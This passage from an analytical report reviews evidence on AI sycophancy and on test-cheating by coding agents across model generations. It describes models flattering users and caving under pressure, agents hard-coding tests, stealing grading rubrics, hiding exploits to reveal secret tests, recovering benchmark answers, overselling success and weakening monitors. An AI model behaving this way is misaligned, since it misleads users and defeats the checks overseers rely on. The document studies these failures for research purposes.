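Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported large improvements.

| Newer model | Compared with | What the company tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | Replies to a fixed set of messages | Sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | GPT-4o | Replies to a fixed set of messages | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.040 |
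| GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | A random sample of real answers | Sycophancy fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying users |
| Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Long simulated conversations | Scores 70–85% lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Real relationship conversations in which older models had been sycophantic | About half the rate |

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that this has more effect on a model than changing the system prompt. Training on the grade also makes the first two rows of the table less convincing, because if the test used a similar grader, GPT-5 could have scored well by learning forms of flattery that the grader missed. The measurement on real traffic is more persuasive, though OpenAI called it preliminary.

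*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the change as a large improvement on obnoxious flattery, but argues that punishing visible sycophancy will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an independent audit from April 2026, tested both models through ChatGPT's own interface and found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, though still at substantial levels. The auditors also ran one test twice, two months apart, through nominally the same API, and the model's behaviour completely reversed. An outside measurement can therefore go out of date without the company announcing any change.

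OpenAI's later reports deal more with users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety points, none about sycophancy, but it does report that Astra handles teenagers' emotional reliance on the chatbot better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

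Anthropic's figures for its 4.5 models come from an automated audit. One Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges, and another grades the transcript, with some human spot checks. The scores are relative, so a 70–85% drop doesn't show how often the models still flatter people. Anthropic also published Petri, a version of the audit that anyone can run, and reported that in November 2025 its models did better on it than all other leading models.

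Anthropic also ran a harder test, with much worse results. It gave the new models real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, and checked whether they would change course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may not have needed much correction. Still, it is odd that the small Haiku did much better than the flagship Opus. Anthropic's explanation is that it trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced this tendency in Opus.

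The 2026 system cards show a similar trade-off. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones). In July, the company called Claude Opus 5 its best-aligned model so far on the automated audit, which covers many behaviours besides flattery.

In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, thezvi recalls that he often found Opus 4.7 sycophantic while many others called it hostile, and he wonders whether the model behaved differently because it knew who he was. If a model does adjust to the person it's talking to, an average score can hide how much it flatters some users.

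### Advice about love and faith

The best evidence on the flattery that remains comes from real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether the chatbot had been willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and given praise in proportion to merit.

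It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In these, Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and sometimes helped people find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness.

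The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic collected the typical ways people push back on relationship advice and used them to write artificial training scenarios. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

The next models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, were less sycophantic about both relationships and other subjects. This is some of the best evidence from sycophancy for incrementalism, because the new training scenarios concerned only relationships and the improvement seems to have spread. But Anthropic says that it changed many things between models and can't tell how much the new training data contributed.

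Relationship advice is hard to test because there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, since someone who says "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that they didn't.

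Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. Their endorsement rates are the share of answers that approved of what the user did, counting only answers that clearly took a position. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 47 percentage points higher. They describe the difference as "50% more", but Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a post on a Korean blog, points out that this figure only makes sense as percentage points. The typical model took a clear position in fewer than a third of its answers, so the share of all answers that endorsed the user was much lower.

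The models also defended people whom others had blamed. On Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole?", users describe a quarrel and others vote on who was to blame. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

They then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic version and others got one that didn't automatically take their side. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In an experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts, the effects were larger, at 62% for feeling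 in the right and 28% for willingness to repair the relationship.

Lee reports that the version published in Science in March 2026 covered 2,405 participants. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

Newer tests suggest that obvious cases are no longer the main problem. Researchers at a technical university in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asks whether it's all right. According to *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини, the chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, but some agreed with the user in morally grey areas, such as white lies told to a partner. The models were at least a year old, and each conversation was a single question and answer. БНТ Новини also reports that Google's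 newest Gemini model misses the company's own target for a balanced system.

### Twenty-five rounds of argument

A single answer is a poor test of how a model responds when people argue with it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong and refuses to be convinced. For up to 25 turns, the simulated user responded to the target model's last answer with a new objection, choosing from 24 tactics such as flawed logic and emotional appeals. Another model judged whether the target had given in. Partial concessions didn't count; the target had to state the user's false claim as its own view, without conditions.

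The test used 100 questions with a false assumption and 100 that took a stereotype for granted. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had given in.

| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
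| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed none of the stereotypes by turn 5, but had endorsed one in five by turn 25. For 2% to 8% of the questions on false facts, the model didn't know the right answer to begin with, and the figures include these questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, so it graded itself in one row. On a sample of 100 turns, it agreed with a human 88% of the time.

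The models often gave in without being persuaded. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the turns in which the model gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal. When a user insisted that the lights weigh the cars, the model held out for eleven turns, then agreed. In its reasoning, it described this agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its answer.

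Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* describes a similar case. ChatGPT held to the scientific consensus on climate change when a journalist invented credentials and a study, but apologised for being "too defensive" when the journalist threatened to leave.

Few users would argue one point for 25 turns, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But longer conversations also increase sycophancy under milder conditions. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), five open models gave sycophantic answers to medical questions in 7.0% of longer exchanges and 2.5% of single-turn ones. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both, so the increase isn't inevitable.

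Tang and colleagues tested only one commercial model from each company, so their results can't show whether resistance is improving. Running the same test on a company's older models, while they are still available, would be an easy way to find out.

### Users who want the flatterer back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Some users protested at once. According to Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate chatbots, these users found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and called GPT-5 stiff and robotic.

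In a short LessWrong post, Adam Newgas compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that has realised its product is addictive and harmful. He writes that OpenAI could conclude from the complaints that sycophancy is terrifying, or that a model's popularity depends on it. He also gives a less sinister reason for the anger, which is that many users effectively got lower usage limits and less capable models. So we can't tell from the protests how many people specifically missed the flattery.

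The experiments by Cheng and colleagues isolate this preference better. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, although it had distorted their judgement. A company that resists this preference may lose users to a competitor.

Developers might solve part of the problem if they could separate warmth from agreement. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study, presented in October 2026, in which four researchers found distinct internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two. A developer might use this to build a friendly chatbot that still tells people when they are wrong. It is less clear whether users would be satisfied with it, since some want agreement more than friendliness.

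User demand makes sycophancy a partly adversarial problem, although nobody is attacking the model. Users prefer agreement, so a company that stops measuring sycophancy will probably drift back towards it, and the fix needs continued spending. Unlike jailbreakers, though, these users don't study the latest patch to design a way round it or post their methods for others to copy, so the pressure doesn't adapt to each fix.

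Training can still produce flattery too subtle for the grader to detect, but unlike an outside attack, training stops when the developer turns it off. Sycophancy therefore looks easier to control than jailbreaks for a company that wants to control it, though the company's incentive to keep doing so is weaker than its ability.

### The goblins

A reward for a "Nerdy" persona led OpenAI's models to overuse the word "goblin", which shows that a reward's unintended effects can spread widely even when no user wants them. OpenAI first noticed the habit after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time,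 and nobody looked for the cause.

The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI investigated. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy persona produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the persona's reward favoured the answers with them.

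OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy persona. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the persona as with it.

OpenAI retired the persona in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. For that model's coding tool, OpenAI instead used an instruction, reproduced by Willison (2026), not to mention goblins, pigeons or several other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

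This is a success for incrementalism, since OpenAI traced a strange behaviour to its source and built tools for finding other strange behaviours. But the repair came about four months after the first count, and one more model inherited the fault before then. The fault was also unusually easy to detect, because anyone can search for the word "goblin". A reward that made a model slightly too willing to take the user's side could spread in the same way, but a word search wouldn't find it.

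## Rates of test-cheating in coding agents across model generations

Test-cheating is easier to count than flattery because researchers can set tasks that show whether a program works or only passes its tests. Several groups have done this since 2025, and Anthropic publishes figures for its own models. The rates range from 0% to over 90%, sometimes for the same model, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

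### Anthropic's series

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, became known for hard-coding tests' expected answers into its programs. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), Anthropic attributed this partly to reinforcement learning that had sometimes rewarded the model for giving tested cases special treatment.

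Anthropic reported less hard-coding in the Claude 4 models that followed in May 2025, and still less in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, quotes the figures from Sonnet 4.5's system card. Anthropic used coding tasks that tend to provoke cheating and checked for it with hidden tests and an automated classifier. Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time, and the classifier flagged 14% of its runs. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%.

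Outsiders can't check these numbers, because Anthropic hasn't released the tasks and describes the classifier only briefly. It also isn't clear what the 5% is a percentage of. Gabor and colleagues tried to reproduce the figure on their own problems by counting the programs from Sonnet 4 that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. These made up 4.2% of all submissions, or 8.7% of successful submissions. A third of them were genuine attempts to solve the problem that contained a mistake.

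Anthropic has also changed its tests. The 2025 figures come from the second version of its task set, so they don't belong in the same series as rates from the first. In 2026 its Mythos Preview model reportedly cheated 37.5% of the time in one condition and 20.0% in another, on coding problems that have no honest solution. Cheating rates tend to be far higher on such problems, where a model can only fail or cheat, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview cheats more readily than Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 1%. To show a trend, Anthropic would need scores for older Claude models on the same impossible problems, under the same conditions.

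Outside researchers' comparisons of several Claude models on the same benchmark support the early part of Anthropic's account. In a May 2026 update covering models up to Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for cheating on ordinary problems, and that the rate fell as Anthropic's later reasoning models became more capable. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than 3.7 Sonnet. So the improvement after 3.7 was probably real, at least on tasks like these.

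### Asking a model not to cheat

The easiest patch is to tell the model to stop cheating, but this did little in the METR experiment mentioned earlier. METR ran the experiment in June 2025, after models from several companies had exploited bugs in its scoring code instead of doing the assigned tasks. Rogero gives the results for all five prompts.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
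|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward-hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the code | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if METR had run each prompt 20 times. If so, the drop from 80% to 70% is a difference of two runs and the rise to 95% a difference of three, and either could be chance. The experiment shows that none of these sentences came close to solving the problem, but not that appealing to the designer's intentions makes a model cheat more.

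According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models cheated even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found similar behaviour in newer agents. It gave seven of them machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to the validity of the results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid.

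Other instructions have worked much better. Zhong and colleagues took existing coding problems and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They compared four prompts, all of which forbade editing the tests. With the looser prompts, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of one set of programming puzzles. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, rather than adapt its code to pass it. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, and the rate for OpenAI's older o3 model fell from over 85% to 33%.

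One likely reason is that the strict prompt gives the model an alternative to cheating, while "Do not cheat" leaves it with a task it can't finish. Zhong and colleagues got a similar effect on realistic software tasks by letting the model hand a faulty task to a human, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. The strict prompt also helped less on these tasks than on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of them without it and 54% with it.

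Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also knew in advance how the models would cheat, and they wrote an instruction against the particular exploit in each test setting. This lowered the cheating rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Cheating nearly disappeared in a simulated sales job but fell much less on coding puzzles. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, where nobody has a full list of exploits. An instruction helps against cheats the developer has already seen, much as OpenAI's November 2023 update helped against published jailbreaks, but neither works very well against new variants.

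### One model, six rates

The same model can look honest or thoroughly dishonest depending on the test. These are results for GPT-5.

| Test | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, solvable puzzles | 0.7% |
| METR's research and software tasks | 2.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues, puzzles with one wrong test | 2.9% |
| Gabor and colleagues, puzzles with unfair tests | 44% |
| Zhong and colleagues, real software with contradictory tests | 54% |
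| Zhong and colleagues, real software with one wrong test | 76% |

Both benchmarks take their puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and their real software from SWE-bench, which is built on past fixes to open-source projects. The METR figure is 18 runs out of 789. The 44% is four problems out of nine, so it is very rough.

Gabor and colleagues tested coding agents in a setting where cheating was easy but unnecessary. The agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, some of the tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything. To detect cheating, the researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem, looked for changes to the test files, had another model read the solution, and checked suspicious cases by hand. On 145 fair problems, OpenAI's agent hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's in 2.1%, while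 Google's agent changed the testing script once.

The measured rate of cheating depends on what counts as cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 also produced "heuristic" solutions to 20.7% of the fair problems. These programs get many cases right without really solving the problem, for instance by computing the answer for small inputs and always returning zero for large ones. Three of them also passed the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. A programmer might consider one a decent attempt or be furious, depending on whether the agent had disclosed the shortcut.

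*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied longer jobs with naturally occurring shortcuts. In one, an agent has to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. Although nothing prevented it from doing the job properly, o3 in one run listed the folder's contents, found a file of precomputed answers that the grader used, and copied them in two steps.

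Thaman tested 13 models on a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard versions had more data, tighter time and memory limits, and misleading material, but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 23 steps on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
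| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. For the two newest Claude models, the increase is too small to be significant by itself, so the evidence is the pattern across models. The smallest rates also need some caution. Thaman ran ten instances of each kind of task per model, with six steps in each, so one exploit in 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%. Yet the paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one kind of task, which seems impossible with so few observations. The large differences, such as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and o3, are more reliable.

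Changing the agents' environment had a bigger effect than changing the difficulty of the tasks. When Thaman restricted file access and checked each step more strictly, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no drop in task success.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though not within the Claude family. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Gabor and colleagues saw no clear trend over time, except that cheating fell among Anthropic's models. Rogero adds a report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, that found more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.

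Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose a model cheats only when it can't solve a problem honestly. Its rate of cheating is then

c = (1 − s) × g

where s is the chance that it solves the problem and g is the chance that it cheats if it doesn't. Say an older model solves half of the problems and cheats on a tenth of the rest, which gives a rate of 5%. A newer model solves 95% and cheats on 40% of the rest, for a rate of 2%. On a test with solvable problems, the newer model looks more honest. On impossible problems s is zero, so the older model cheats 10% of the time and the newer one 40%. Both tests would be accurate, and they would rank the two models in opposite order.

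Real models are more complicated than this. The o3 run with the log file shows that a model may also cheat to save effort. And g depends on ability as well as willingness, because a model has to understand a program to find a way around its tests. That may be why Zhong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The apparent conflict with Thaman's result may arise because Thaman made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, whereas in a complicated SWE-bench task the shortcut may also be hard to find.

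SpecBench measures something else again. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 large programs, from a small data-format reader to an entire operating-system kernel. The agent could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features, as real users would. The "reward hacking gap" is

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of hidden ones. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap also widened with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation between runs (R² = 0.21).

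Some of this was outright cheating. When asked to write a compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table, which had the higher visible score.

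Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but broke when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information about columns. If a human programmer had written it, we would usually call this a bug rather than cheating. So weaker models' larger gaps mostly mean that they write worse software. This matters to anyone who trusts a passing test report, but it isn't much evidence about whether capable models are more honest.

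Training seems to explain more of the variation in cheating rates than capability does. Thaman measured rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pre-training. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed its instructions more after that training, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in others, as one would expect if the models had learned to do this on coding problems.

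Their suite is also the broadest of the five. Five of its eight settings have nothing to do with code. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers check whether it leaves out the link more often with angry customers. In another, the agent has to summarise several articles, but one is missing, and the agent can get full marks by inventing a summary of it. All the models tested, which ranged from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, gamed most of the settings at least some of the time, and xAI's Grok 4 did so the most.

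Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented summaries least often. The result for 3.7 Sonnet is surprising because it is notorious for cheating in Anthropic's own series and on Gabor's benchmark. I take this as a warning against treating cheating as one trait that a model has more or less of. A developer could stop one model from hard-coding and learn very little about whether the next would invent a summary.

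### Harder tasks in 2026

METR's results from early 2026 conflict with the impression from late 2025 that Anthropic had test-cheating nearly under control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent 16 February to 16 March studying AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, writes that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a programming task called MirrorCode. Rogero says the model tried various elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software.

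The 80% figure comes from one unfinished task, and attempts to cheat don't always succeed, so it doesn't estimate how often Opus 4.6 cheats in general. It does show that low cheating rates on older tests don't carry over to harder ones. Gabor and colleagues had kept their problems the same while the models improved, and they wrote that they couldn't rule out that cheating was being "pushed to harder tasks" instead of declining.

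In June 2026, Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Whether that is cheating depends on the purpose of the run. An employer might be happy for an agent to find an existing fix, but a tester learns almost nothing from it about what the agent can do.

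METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also estimated Sol's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

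The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 45% of runs, cheats to pass in 25% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 45%, and these tasks are beyond the model's time horizon. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the rate is 45 out of 75, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. Under either of the last two rules, the horizon falls among longer tasks, where the tester has few results and the estimate depends heavily on extrapolation.

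None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the work without cheating, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, but it may have cheated because it was stuck. Cheating had become so common that METR didn't regard any of the results as a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

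### A falling rate and a rising count

A company can lower its agent's rate of cheating on every kind of task and still see more cheating in total. Suppose that users give an agent a million tasks in its first year, a tenth of them hard, and it cheats on 4% of the standard tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The company then trains a better model, which cheats on 1% of standard tasks and 10% of hard ones. Because the new model is more capable, users give it four million tasks a year, half of them hard. The number of tasks with cheating rises from 56,000 a year to 220,000.

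| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on a fixed test of standard tasks | 4% | 1% |
| Rate on hard tasks | 20% | 10% |
| Standard tasks in use | 900,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hard tasks in use | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Incidents on standard tasks | 36,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents on hard tasks | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| All incidents | 56,000 | 220,000 |
| Incidents per task | 5.6% | 5.5% |

The company could truthfully announce that its model cheats 75% less on its standard test. In actual use, the agent would still cheat on about one task in eighteen, and the number of incidents would have nearly quadrupled. If people had kept to a million tasks, that number would have stayed almost the same, at 55,000.

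The figures are invented, but Thaman's results make the first assumption plausible, since every model cheated more on the hard versions. The second assumption, that people give better agents harder work, is also plausible, because that is mostly why people build better agents.

An incrementalist can fairly reply that the patches in this example worked, because the second model is less likely to cheat on any given task. This is an improvement by the standard of convergence, which requires fewer failures for the same use. But the harm depends on what people do with the agent, and here the improvement only just offsets the harder tasks they give it. To distinguish progress on fixed tasks from progress in actual use, a developer would have to keep an old test unchanged and also publish cheating rates on a second test that gets harder with each model, for instance by always choosing tasks that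 the current model solves about half the time.

Studying real work avoids some of these problems. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, a study of real coding sessions that Rogero summarises. It looked for "overselling", which is lying about whether the task succeeded, and "monitor evasion", which is weakening the processes that monitor or review the agent's work. Transluce found high rates of both in a collection of sessions called SWE-chat, and rated nearly 2% as severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential.

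Overselling, in which an agent reports a success it hasn't had, is closely related to test-cheating. In an ordinary session there may be no hidden grader, and the nearest thing to a score is the user's belief that the work is done. An agent can earn that belief by overselling instead of doing the work. At a 2% rate of severe incidents, someone who runs 50 sessions a month would have about one a month, if their sessions were like the ones in the study.

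That is much lower than METR's 80%, and probably more relevant to most users, whose tasks aren't designed to defeat the best models. It is also a single measurement, so it can't show whether agents are cheating more or less over time. Repeating the study on later sessions would help if the reviewers also recorded how hard the tasks were and could still recognise the cheating. Recognising it may be the harder of the two. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models caught 86–89% of known cheating in short puzzles but only 42–65% in larger software projects. In one case they missed, the agent had explained its cheat as a way of keeping the program compatible with older versions.

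## Closing loopholes in training and test environments

One way to stop models from cheating on tests is to repair the environment until only an honest solution earns the score. Reinforcement learning would then never reward cheating.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability s and a cheat succeeds with probability q. Training strengthens whichever succeeds more often. If s is 30% and q is 80%, the agent learns to cheat. If the developer closes most of the loopholes and q falls to 5%, training favors honest attempts. But if a task has no honest solution, s is zero, and training favors cheating as long as any loophole still works. So a developer has to remove such tasks as well as loopholes.

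Developers close loopholes in rounds. They read records of what the agent did, find a cheat, remove whatever made it possible, run the training again and look for the next one.

### Qwen's blocker

Alibaba's Qwen team went through several such rounds with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight coding model from February 2026. Many of its training tasks were real bugs from GitHub projects, and the correct fixes were already public. An agent could earn the reward by finding the fix in the project's version history instead of working it out.

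The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the standard protection, removing later versions and links to the online copy from each project, stopped working later in training. As the model became more capable, agents tried to reconnect projects to GitHub or download the missing history with other tools.

Cutting off internet access would have closed all these routes, but the team thought this unreasonable because agents need the internet to install software and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and a keyword for network access, and told the agent what it had done wrong. Agents trained without this blocker learned to retrieve the published fixes, whereas training with it increased the average run from 50 turns to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long problems.

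After inspecting runs by hand, the team wrote that the cheating was "effectively eliminated", but it gave no count. People reading runs are most likely to recognise the kinds of cheating they already know about, and the rule covers only the routes its writers thought of.

Other developers could close the original loophole more easily because the maintainers of SWE-bench, which had the same loophole, had published a fix. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes applying the fix to the company's own training tasks and reports no reward hacking afterwards. By October 2026, wiping project history and cutting off the network were routine precautions in *CodeLift* (2026), a method for training coding agents.

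But a shared fix helps only where somebody applies it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study from November, still found leading coding models looking up later fixes in the histories of test projects. The commands they used are common in ordinary programming, so banning them outright would also obstruct honest work.

A test of web research has to give the model access to the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a published test of finding obscure facts online, and had tried to recover the answers. Anthropic counted two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Checking only for wrongly earned points would have missed the sixteen failures, even though the model was trying to cheat in those cases too.

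### Checkers that fall behind

The Qwen team was more pessimistic by June. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that checking a coding agent's solution has become harder than producing one. A good check has to be practical to run throughout training, measure what the user wants, and hold up against an agent that is learning to get past it. Automated tests are practical to run and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges cover more, but a stronger agent learns to exploit them. Human experts are accurate and hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

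For example, the team trained agents to build web pages and had a model judge the code and screenshots. The agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the finished page in a browser avoided this problem.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched", and that developers must keep improving the checker as the agent improves. It cites Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program does. The theorem gives only limited support to this conclusion, because a developer needs a checker only for the programs that agents actually write. The practical worry is that training pushes agents towards the programs that the checker gets wrong.

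The team's experiments suggest that repairing the environment helps but isn't enough. The team first removed later project history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed training runs by its Qwen-Turbo model, 60% of which passed. The pass rate was lower for runs in which the agent searched through project history or tampered with tests, so the team thinks those loopholes had mostly stopped working. But in 4.3% of runs the agent retrieved material that revealed the solution, and 72% of those passed. These comparisons are weak evidence about cause, because an agent may try a shortcut only when it is stuck on a hard task, which would lower the pass rate even if the shortcut sometimes worked.

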